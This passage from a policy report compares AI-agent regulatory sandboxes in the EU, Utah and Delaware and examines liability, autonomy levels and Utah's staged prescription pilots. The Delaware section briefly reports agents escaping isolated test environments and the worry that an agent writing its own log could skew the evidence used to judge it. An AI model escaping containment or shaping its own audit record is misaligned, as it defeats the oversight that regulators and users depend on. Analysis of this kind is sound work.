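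Delaware's draft is more specific about reporting. A participant would have to notify the state promptly of adverse events, submit periodic reports, open its records to an audit on request and keep them for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. If the product failed early, the participant would also have to report how it had protected the businesses that had dealt with it.

At the end of an EU test, the regulator writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. If the company asks, the regulator also provides written proof of the activities it completed. The company can use both documents in its conformity assessment. However, Ahern points out that leaving a sandbox doesn't create a presumption of conformity. The Spanish company could finish its test successfully and still fail the assessment, for example if it tested the agent on office jobs but wants to sell it to hospitals.

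A company leaving a sandbox must also provide for anyone who still depends on the agent. In Delaware, a company would announce its exit at least 30 days before its period ended and wind the test down within 60 days afterwards. It would have to perform any continuing duties or arrange for someone else to do so. The job-screening agent's developer would need a similar arrangement for candidates still waiting for an answer, since they didn't choose to depend on a trial.

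### What a company gains in the EU

Besides advice, the main legal benefit of an EU sandbox is protection from fines. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, authorities may not fine a participant for infringing the Act if the participant follows its plan, the terms of participation and, in good faith, the regulator's guidance. The participant is still liable under ordinary law for damage to third parties. If the job-screening agent sends a candidate's medical history to the wrong employer, the company may avoid a fine if it met these conditions, but the candidate can still sue.

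It is less clear whether a regulator can relax the Act's requirements during the test. Ahern says it can't, and expects this to make the sandboxes less attractive. Buscemi and colleagues, who describe their reading of the law as provisional, say regulators may grant temporary exemptions, for example from duties to keep documents or logs, if fundamental rights aren't at risk. Ahern's reading fits Article 57 better, which tells regulators to use their discretion "within the limits of the relevant law". A regulator can be flexible about how a company meets a requirement without having the power to waive it.

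This matters for autonomy because human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. An EU sandbox can help a company test what kind of oversight is enough, perhaps by comparing a recruiter who approves each rejection with one who reviews a sample. On Ahern's reading, it can't excuse the company from oversight altogether, even if the agent performs very well.

The AI Act originally required EU member states to have at least one national sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A country may share a sandbox with others instead of building its own.

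The Omnibus also allows, but doesn't require, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most general AI models, to create a sandbox for the whole EU. The amended Article 57 limits this sandbox to systems under the Office's own supervision, which are mainly those built on a general-purpose model by the company, or the corporate group, that made the model. The summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the impression that any AI system could enter.

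That covers many of the best-known agents, because large AI developers often build agents on their own models. The Spanish company would probably use someone else's model, so it would normally have to apply to a national sandbox. The law gives small and medium-sized companies priority in the EU-wide sandbox, but few are likely to have built both a general-purpose model and an agent.

Parliament also extended real-world testing to more high-risk systems in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* says the new testing provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies therefore gained this wider permission a year before member states must provide the sandboxes.

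Few countries were ready for the original deadline. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, reports Ahern's count from August 2025, when only Spain had a sandbox running. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans. These figures add up to 26 of the 27 member states. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the Spanish authority published guidelines based on that experience. Marcelin still relied on the 2025 count in April 2026, and it is unclear how many sandboxes have opened since.

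Differences between national sandboxes could become a problem as more of them open. Ahern warns that companies may engage in "sandbox arbitrage", choosing the country whose regulator interprets the Act most leniently. Developers of job-screening agents, for example, would have reason to prefer a regulator that accepted a weekly check of rejected candidates as human oversight over one that required a person to approve each rejection.

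Marcelin cites research from 2022 that found AI sandboxes already established outside the EU, in the UK and Norway. Buscemi and colleagues note that Singapore was among the first countries to copy the FCA's financial sandbox. Neither account describes special terms for agents in these programmes.

### Utah's agreements

Utah's Senate Bill 149 of 2024 authorised the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its Division of Professional Licensing to sign regulatory mitigation agreements, which exempt companies from some rules. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the agreements behind three of Utah's staged medical pilots. Each agreement names the company, describes the service and lists the legal provisions the state will not enforce. One agreement's list includes the state's Telehealth Act and parts of its laws on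 pharmacy, medicine and physical therapy.

The relief covers only the company and certain clinicians who work with it, and only for the service described. If a company with an agreement to renew prescriptions also began changing doses, the state could take action over the changes. Utah can't waive federal law, so the federal rules on prescriptions, controlled drugs and medical devices still apply. The agreements don't protect anyone from liability, and the professional standard of care, which courts use to judge whether treatment was negligent, stays the same.

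Each agreement requires the company to achieve certain results and get the Office's approval before it can reduce human oversight. The state can therefore offer less oversight in return for good evidence. An EU regulator could write similar conditions into a sandbox plan, but it has less to offer if it can't relax the Act's requirements.

A promise not to enforce a rule is weaker than an exemption from it. A company that is legally exempt from a licensing rule doesn't break the rule by operating without a licence, but it may still be breaking the rule if the state has only agreed not to enforce it. The difference could matter in a private lawsuit, because an injured patient who never signed the company's agreement with the state might argue that the breach is evidence of carelessness.

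A Delaware law in force since 23 April 2026 bars any nonhuman entity, including an AI agent, from holding a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the state's AI laws. Utah's agreements don't license software either, but they determine what the state will do if software performs some of a licensed person's work.

### Delaware's companies run by agents

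Delaware chose to build a sandbox specifically for AI agents. Governor Matt Meyer signed House Joint Resolution 7 on 23 July 2025. It directed the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a sandbox for new technologies that use agentic AI (AI that can make decisions and take actions), according to the Office of the Governor of Delaware's *Legislative Advisory #20* (2025). Creating the sandbox requires a further law, and according to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), the Commission would draft one by January 2026.

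Officials picked corporate governance as the first field because so many companies are incorporated in Delaware. Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* reports that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, asked whether an agent should be able to set up a company. She admitted that officials had more questions than answers. In December 2025, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* still described a subcommittee working on a draft. The version now public is dated 2 June 2026.

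The draft would create a new kind of legal entity, the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AIC has one owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and carry on any lawful business except banking. Inside the sandbox it may deal only with organisations, because the draft's definition of a counterparty excludes individuals. An AIC therefore couldn't refund shoppers directly, but it could check and pay a supplier's invoice.

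Before dealing with another organisation, the AIC would have to tell it who owns the AIC, that the state doesn't endorse the AIC, when the test will end, how the owner's liability is limited and where to complain. A state agency that administers a rule could veto an exemption from it. The Secretary of State could suspend an AIC immediately on reasonable grounds, such as acting outside its approved purpose. The company could appeal to the sandbox committee, which the Secretary of State chairs, but the draft allows no further appeal.

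That gives one official a great deal of influence over a programme that she promotes and the state hopes to earn money from. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that company taxes and fees provide about a third of Delaware's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez described a new type of entity as a huge benefit to that revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. Someone with no stake in the number of AICs would be better placed to decide appeals, though the state's financial interest doesn't mean it would ignore danger.

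The timetable is also flawed. The sandbox would last 30 months and each test up to 24, so a company that formed its AIC after the first six months couldn't run a full-length test. The committee's final report would be due six months after the last test, but the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. If the sandbox started as late as the draft allows and ran its full length, the report could be due after the act had expired. Legislators would then have to rely on interim reports, which the committee isn't required to publish.

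Some descriptions of the proposal include safeguards that the June draft lacks. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) says that each agent would have limits encoded into it and would check planned activities against them. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) says that an attorney would review the AIC's logs. The June draft does require the agent to document its actions in a signed record. The proposal may have changed since June, and both additions would improve it. Fasken notes the concern that an agent might influence the evidence officials use to assess it, and an agent that writes its own log could easily do so.

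Reports of agents escaping from isolated test environments made some legislators more cautious. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the sandbox subcommittee, replied that those incidents involved technical barriers, while Delaware is proposing a legal framework. In an interview for WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*, he compared the barriers to a firewall and the framework to a fire code. The distinction is correct, but the legal framework is useful only if developers can build technical barriers that work. Delaware's draft relies on the applicant's sworn statement that it can shut its agent down, and the incidents are a reason to test that ability before admitting the applicant to the sandbox.

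As of 30 October 2026, the AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. A US House committee had demanded documents because it was concerned that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless acts. On 30 November, Fasken reported that the proposal was awaiting the legislature's return in January 2027. Delaware therefore had a resolution and a draft bill at that point but had not set up a sandbox.

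| | EU AI Act | Utah | Delaware's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company gains | Guidance, supervised tests and protection from AI Act fines | The state doesn't enforce named rules | Exemption from named rules and permission to form an AIC |
| What still applies | The Act's requirements, on Ahern's reading | Federal law, the standard of care and all rules not named | Criminal and consumer-protection law and all rules not named |
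| Who owes damages | The participant, under ordinary liability law | Whoever ordinary law makes liable | The AIC, and its owner in some cases |
| How it treats autonomy | The sandbox plan can set conditions | Human review decreases by stages | The agent works without routine supervision |
| Position in late 2026 | National sandboxes due by August 2027 | In operation | Not yet before the legislature |

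### Whether sandbox laws use numbered levels

None of these three programmes appears to use a numbered scale of autonomy. The AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but doesn't number those levels in its definition or sandbox rules. According to Holland & Knight, Utah's agreements reduce a clinician's involvement in phases. Delaware's draft has no scale. A law or agreement for one of the many other sandboxes may well include one.

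Delaware's draft sets a threshold for autonomy without assigning it a numbered level. It defines an AI agent as software that pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". A Level 1 agent, which waits for instructions, clearly wouldn't qualify, and a Level 3 agent that regularly consulted its user probably wouldn't. A Level 4 agent might qualify if it rarely needed approval, and a Level 5 agent would. The draft's definition therefore starts near the top of the scale, whereas a staged trial would start with close supervision.

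The committee may attach conditions to its approval, so it could require a person to approve large payments. But if a person had to approve every payment, the software might no longer meet the definition of an agent, and the AIC would have no lawful manager. The drafters could solve this by defining an agent by its ability to act and using the conditions to set the amount of supervision.

According to Ahern, Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, based his original idea for regulatory sandboxes on clinical trials, in which a new drug normally goes through several phases of testing before general sale. Utah's agreements also use phases, and an EU regulator could add them through the sandbox plan. A numbered level would then be a convenient shorthand for the human role in each phase, provided the plan also listed the agent's tools and reserved actions.

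### Who compensates the injured

A licensing rule keeps unqualified people out and also identifies someone answerable for the work, whom a licensing board can discipline. When a sandbox waives the rule, an injured person may still have a right to compensation, but it can be harder to know whom to claim it from.

Suppose an agent in a Utah-style pilot approves a treatment that harms a patient. If a clinician reviewed the decision before it took effect, the patient can argue that the clinician should have caught the mistake. If the clinician reviewed it a week later, the patient might instead blame the company for a faulty product, or the clinician for poor supervision. The standard of care hasn't changed, but it developed for professionals who make decisions themselves, so a court would have to work out how it applies to someone who only checks software's decisions.

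The EU's rule has a similar gap. Participants "remain liable" under existing law, so an injured person keeps the claims they would have outside the sandbox but gains no new ones. If national law requires the candidate whose medical history leaked to prove that the company was careless, she has to prove it in the sandbox too. The regulator's approval of the plan might help the company's defence, although the protection for following guidance in good faith covers only fines.

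Delaware's draft covers liability in much more detail, and this is also its most disputed part. The AIC alone owes its debts, including damages. Its owner isn't liable for them merely for owning the AIC, and isn't liable for the agent's actions if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. Adequate capitalisation means, among other things, that the AIC could pay its debts as they fell due and held at least the minimum cash that the Secretary of State sets.

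The owner loses this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or by allowing it to do business that the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose. The draft's definition of "wilful" includes cases where the person should have known that the conduct was illegal. An owner can also be liable under other laws for its own conduct, such as giving an agent a supplier's stolen passwords.

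Many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to prove when no person made the decision. The Delaware draft would therefore presume that an agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its abilities and training, and that it intends the consequences a sensible person would foresee. This would help claimants, though it is hard to set limits on what a model trained on much of the internet can derive. Winning a claim against an AIC would still be useful only if the AIC had money to pay it.

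Suppose an AIC holds $300,000, enough for its business, when its agent corrupts a supplier's records and causes $1 million of damage. The supplier can collect the $300,000. Fasken asks what happens to the other $700,000, and the draft is unclear. The owner must add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and a creditor can enforce that duty. The supplier could argue that the damage left the AIC short of capital, so the owner must pay in the $700,000. The owner would reply that this would make limited liability meaningless. Legislators should settle the point before a court has to.

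Supporters see the AIC as a way to hold someone accountable. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that autonomous business will happen anyway, and that a legal entity with capital and a log gives injured parties a specific entity to sue. Without one, they expect the activity to move abroad and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Nay's company, Norm Ai, is leading a partnership with the state to develop the framework, so both have an interest in its success.

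The argument is strongest for agents that nobody would otherwise admit to owning, and weaker for those that belong to ordinary companies, which can already be sued and may have more money than an AIC would. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that owners would join for the liability shield, which he compared to the one that protects owners of any limited liability company. If owners join to reduce their liability, some injured parties will be able to recover less than they otherwise could. Frank Burns, a Delaware legislator, expects the shield to encourage the use of riskier models.

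Disclosure protects people who choose to deal with an AIC better than it protects outsiders. A supplier who learns that it is dealing with an AIC can ask for payment in advance or a guarantee from the owner. The supplier's employees, whose bank details the agent might leak, can't do this because they never agreed to deal with it and may never have heard of it. The draft asks applicants to describe risks to such outsiders but doesn't require insurance for them. Fasken raises insurance and a guarantee from the parent company as possible additions. Either would let the state keep the AIC without leaving outsiders to bear the largest losses.

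The same remedy would work in any sandbox. A regulator could require a participant to carry insurance that pays injured people first and then lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. The patient in the Utah example could then be paid without first having to find out whether the software or the clinician was to blame. The premium would also give the regulator a rough outside estimate of the risk, since an insurer that expects many claims will charge more.

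### Liability and the level of autonomy

Some lawyers and researchers think autonomy levels could help courts and legislators decide who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. In *Levels of Autonomy: Liability in the age of AI Agents*, Soder, Smakman and colleagues propose a preliminary set of levels to structure discussion of who should be liable. They draw on how self-driving vehicles are governed and use the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a case study. Under that Act, while a car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is largely immune from prosecution for how it drives, and an authorised company takes on that responsibility.

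For AI agents, this idea would shift responsibility from the user towards the developer as autonomy rises. At Level 1, a clerk at an online shop tells the refund agent to pay a customer $60, and it does. If the customer was owed nothing, the clerk made the mistake and the shop should bear the loss. At Level 5, nobody at the shop takes part in the decision. If the agent misreads a clear policy and pays 400 false claims overnight, the developer was in a much better position than the shop to prevent it. Making the developer pay gives it a reason to test more carefully and avoids blaming a person who could only watch.

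Liability is harder to assign at the intermediate levels. At Level 4, the clerk approves refunds above $200. Blaming her or the shop for every bad refund she approves may be unfair, because approvers can miss most of the dangerous actions they see, as Anthropic's testers did, and a developer can make errors even harder to catch by showing the approver too little information. If approval automatically moved liability to the user, developers could add an approval button mainly to protect themselves. A fairer rule would make liability depend on whether the approver had the information, time and authority to refuse.

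The comparison with cars is also imperfect because a car's maker largely decides how much driving the software can do, while an agent's user can often change its level. If the shop turns off the approval setting, the agent goes from Level 4 to Level 5 without the developer doing anything. A rule based only on the level would then move liability to the developer, so the shop could reduce its own liability by dismissing its clerk. Liability should therefore depend partly on who chose the level and whether the developer designed and tested the agent for that level.

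The agent's action space raises the same problem. The developer may have tested the refund agent with four tools, and the shop may then have given it access to its supplier accounts. If the agent then pays a supplier twice, the shop's decision to add an untested tool matters more than the agent's Level 4 autonomy. There may also be several developers, since one company can make the model, another the agent and a third the payment software, and the autonomy level doesn't determine how to divide the loss among them.

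An autonomy certificate of the kind Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose could help divide liability, because it records the autonomy level, tools and setting for which a developer has produced evidence. The developer could answer for errors made within those limits, and the shop for errors caused by exceeding them. A sandbox agreement could also divide liability for each stage of a trial. It might make the clinic responsible while its staff review every decision in advance, and require the developer to carry the insurance once the staff review only a sample. The agreement can't bind an injured outsider, but it can settle which party will ultimately pay.

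## Utah's staged medical pilots

Among existing programs, Utah's medical pilots come closest to granting autonomy in stages. In the oldest, software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. In a newer one, an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. Physicians approve every prescription at first. If the results are good, they later check only some prescriptions, after the software has sent them out.

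### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians for $39. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of its pilot. Although the title calls it a draft, all the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. The programme went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

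Suppose a man in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. He creates an account, proves his identity and uploads a photograph of the bottle. The software reads the drug and dose, checks that the name on the bottle matches his, and looks him up in Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions patients have filled. It asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects, new illnesses, recent laboratory tests or allergies. It also checks his other medicines for interactions. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the software can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply and send the prescription to his pharmacy. The charge is $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

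The software may not start a new drug or change a dose. The signed list has 192 entries in nine classes and includes painkillers, vitamins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and the company also left out injectable drugs. After a limited number of renewals, a patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

The software has to refer a case to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, is too complex or contains conflicting information. For example, a physician takes over if Surescripts shows that another doctor has since changed the man's dose. The man can also ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the prescription came from an AI system and can also refer it to a physician. But if the software can't read the man's label or match his name, it gives him only an email address for technical support, so an early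 failure may leave him without a renewal or a clinician.

The state wants to find out whether easier renewals help people keep taking their medicine. Most Utah counties have too few primary care physicians. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to people not taking medicines as prescribed. He attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes cost. Easier renewals won't help people who can't afford a drug or who stop taking it because of side effects, so they could prevent far fewer than 125,000 deaths a year.

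Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care is also a different task from renewal, since it usually begins with a new complaint, while a renewal depends on whether an old treatment still suits the patient. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an opinion article first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, called the prelaunch evidence limited. It also warned that patients might lose a reason to see a doctor, because physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for other checks. The limit on successive renewals partly addresses this concern.

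### The three stages

The agreement requires prior review of every renewal decision for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000, the software may send prescriptions itself, but physicians must review every decision afterwards. Physicians then review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Later accounts differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says physicians sample 10% of cases in the second stage and check cases at random in the third. Dinsmore also describes a sample of about 10% straight after prior review. However, Utah's April 2026 letter to its Medical Licensing Board still described the second stage as clinician review soon after each prescription goes out, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* doesn't list a change to sampling among the contract amendments. The signed terms are therefore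 the safer guide. The difference is large, because with 10% sampling, about 900 of the next 1,000 patients would have no physician check their renewals unless someone referred the case.

| | Doctronic, as signed | Doctronic, with later changes and press accounts | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | First 250 patients | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 100 patients |
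| Second stage | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | About 10% of cases | Every prescription for the next 400 patients, weekly |
| Third stage | 5–10% each month | Random checks | At least 10% each month |

The state changed how Doctronic leaves the first stage. Each medication group now advances separately, once the pharmacy has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office approves. Under the old rule, prior review for blood thinners could have ended after 250 patients, even if most of them took blood pressure tablets. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group advances.

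A group can still mix easy and difficult drugs. Aspirin is in the same class as apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding, so simple aspirin renewals would count towards ending prior review for apixaban. The count is also now based on prescriptions, whereas in the signed agreement it was based on patients. Pavelle says many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people.

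The agreement lists measures for the first stage, including how often physicians agree with the software, but not the score that Doctronic has to reach. According to the Office's FAQ, a clinical tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it advances. But Doctronic's published agreement would let officials decide after seeing the results whether 91% was good enough.

### The first five months

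In May 2026, the state published a datasheet on the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data by reviewing the software's work. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* explains which cases each percentage refers to.

| Result | Share | Cases it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| The software recommended renewal | 72% | All requests |
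| The software referred the case to a physician | 28% | All requests |
| The first physician agreed with renewal | 91% | Recommended renewals |
| The first or second physician agreed with renewal | 97% | Recommended renewals |
| The physician agreed with the referral | 69% | Referred cases |
| The physician found the referral overly cautious | 31% | Referred cases |

For every 1,000 requests, the software would recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would accept 655 of these and want more information, such as a laboratory result, about the other 65. A second physician would consider 43 of those 65 appropriate without it, leaving 22 that neither physician accepted. The remaining 280 requests would be referred to a physician, though about 87 of them would have been suitable for renewal without the referral.

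The 97% agreement rate is less reassuring than it looks because a second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information. The second review could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 accepted renewals, they would probably have questioned some of them. According to slides from the State of Utah, state officials told the Board that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that some of the disagreement reflects differences between physicians, but it doesn't establish which physician was right.

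The physicians also judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that it asked the right questions. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay and the software didn't find out, the physician might agree with a mistaken renewal. The reviewers are also connected to a company that wants to reach the next stage, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small.

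After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" on a published risk scale. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the software found possible weaknesses, but the Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that the software couldn't dispense controlled substances. A physician approved every prescription, so the absence of serious incidents is evidence about the software and its reviewers together.

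The Office also had no robust evidence of benefit at that point. It had planned to measure most outcomes in later stages and could report only anecdotes about help in several languages and round-the-clock service.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which referrals were overly cautious. However, in a datasheet quoted by TechTarget, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Tuning would reduce unnecessary referrals, but the system could also start approving renewals in some of the 69% of referred cases where physicians considered referral appropriate. It would therefore make sense to return to advance review for the newly approved kinds of case.

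The Office says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases. This is hard to achieve completely, because the company has to provide a physician's time for each referral.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the software was in use. They also argued that a renewal is not routine paperwork, because a physician has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that assessment, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

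The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. The state could change or cancel the pilot if the software missed its safety benchmarks. Several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch, and the Office's director, Zach Boyd, had explained it to the Board in March. The state also denied the Board's allegation that it had a financial motive, and suggested that the Board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

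While a physician approves every prescription, suspending the pilot would do little to protect patients and would cut off the evidence that the state wants. But the state's main answer applies only to the first stage. The Board objected to renewals without a physician's assessment, which the second and third stages are meant to allow. In its reply, the state didn't claim that anyone had consulted the Board before the launch. Doctronic had promised in its plan to share its benchmark results with the Board, so the company expected the Board to learn from the pilot but not to help design it.

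The Board advises the Division and can't stop a pilot itself. In its reply, the state invited the Board to examine agreement and referral rates, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists. The Board and the Office have since set up a joint working group that meets regularly. Applicants must now present clinical proposals to the group and revise them in response to feedback from the group and other reviewers.

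The state also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative listed as part of a headache medicine. If the state made no other changes, 190 entries remain.

When the *JAMA Health Forum* article appeared in March, nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The Office has since begun one, which includes outside validation of the data Doctronic reports. New applicants will have to undergo clinical and technical vetting by Office-approved evaluators. For Doctronic, independent evaluation would be especially useful before the second stage, because after that fewer physicians will see each case in time to correct it.

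### Health records and riskier drugs

Critics of the pilot also objected that the software couldn't see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts can show that a man collected his tablets every month, but not that his kidneys have since begun to fail. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considered three options:

- **Option A:** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's electronic record from another provider or the patient accepted a free video visit.
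- **Option B:** Doctronic would recommend one of these on the first or second visit, but a patient who gave a reason could decline both and still get a renewal.
- **Option C:** The pilot would continue without a new condition.

The Office recommended Option B. An estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and Option A might exclude many of the people the pilot could help most. The Office also compared the software with ordinary practice rather than with an ideal physician. Busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission.

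The comparison is fair but has limits, as the memorandum states. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, while Doctronic's software conducts a written conversation. In addition, the pilot treats long-term illness, for which changes in a patient's record over time matter most.

The Office's other argument for Option B is weaker. The Office considered full records less necessary because Doctronic's list already excluded drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, it names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, both of which are on the list. It also proposes that patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, have current laboratory values on file, and that those taking chlorthalidone, which lowers blood pressure, have a blood test within 30 days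 of the first refill. These new requirements are sensible, but they make it hard to argue that the listed drugs need little monitoring.

For the clotting drugs, the software would also have to ask about bruising, bleeding, recent procedures and new painkillers, and refer the patient to a physician if any answer is yes. The first renewal would cover only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician around day 90. For prednisone and similar steroids, the software couldn't renew short courses, and long-term users would need regular visits. A drug's risk would therefore determine how much the software may do alone, even within the same stage.

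The memorandum also challenged Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for harm from renewal decisions. Its FAQ now says that participants may not broadly disclaim liability and must either carry insurance covering AI-related clinical risks or self-insure. The slides shown to the Board list improved record requirements and clearer terms of service among the changes to the pilot, but don't specify whether patients can still decline to share their records.

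### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health began treating patients for acne in Utah on 5 October 2026. Its app does more than Doctronic's because it decides whether to start a treatment. A patient answers questions about their health for 10 to 15 minutes and uploads photographs of their face. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, considers the patient's medical history and chooses from eight approved creams and gels. The patient checks in every week, and a clinician takes over if the treatment isn't working. A free video consultation with a physician is available at any hour.

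The software may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug with serious side effects. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* also lists a weakened immune system as an exclusion. Some of these limits depend on patients answering honestly and completely, since the software can't detect pregnancy from a photograph of a face.

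In the first stage, two independent physicians licensed in Utah must both review and approve every prescription before the app sends it to a pharmacy. This stage covers the first 100 patients, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). For the next 400, a physician reviews the prescriptions weekly after the app has issued them. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, puts the second group at about 500 patients, perhaps because the first two stages together cover 500.

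Nolla's stages have firmer conditions than Doctronic's. Under the Office's FAQ, physicians and the software must agree at least 95% of the time before the company can apply for the second stage. The software must also have missed no "hard stops", the rules that block excluded patients. Nolla has to meet these standards across "hundreds of cases", which is difficult to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. Either some patients will account for several cases or the company will need more patients than the press reports suggest.

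If a serious adverse event, data breach or critical failure occurs later, Nolla must report it within 24 hours. The software then loses its permission to prescribe on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. This happens automatically, so nobody has to negotiate it while patients may be at risk. Doctronic's agreement also requires reports of harm, but it doesn't set a deadline or provide for an automatic return to prior review.

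According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, Nolla says its software agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests. Fadul says the company tested over 10,000 cases. The agreement rate is the company's own figure and is only slightly above the required 95%.

Nolla met the Medical Licensing Board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews. These steps address complaints that the Board was involved too late in Doctronic's pilot and that the company's own physicians produced the evidence.

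The American Medical Association (AMA), a national organisation of physicians, still objects. Its chief executive, John Whyte, reacted to Doctronic's pilot in January with cautious optimism, according to the Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*. He was more critical after Nolla's launch, arguing in Entrepreneur's *Utah's Breakout Star Is an AI App That Writes Acne Prescriptions* that AI tools "shouldn't autonomously be trying to practice medicine". He told the *Los Angeles Times* that any tools that did so should have to meet the same high standards as people, and that he didn't think they could.

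Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, replies that creams and gels carry little risk. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and patients can buy some of the drugs without a prescription. The app costs about $5 a month and mixed medicines about $50 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist. These are good reasons to run the trial for mild acne. They don't answer Whyte's broader objection, because success with eight skin treatments would show little about whether software could safely start someone on a blood thinner.

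### Where the pilots stand

Doctronic was still in the first stage about seven months into its partnership with the state. Its initial term ended in October 2026, and the Office had to decide whether to extend it. HealthDay reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme, but it is unclear whether the Office granted a formal extension or whether any medication group has moved to the second stage. The Office's FAQ allows two extensions of 12 months, although Doctronic's signed agreement mentions only one.

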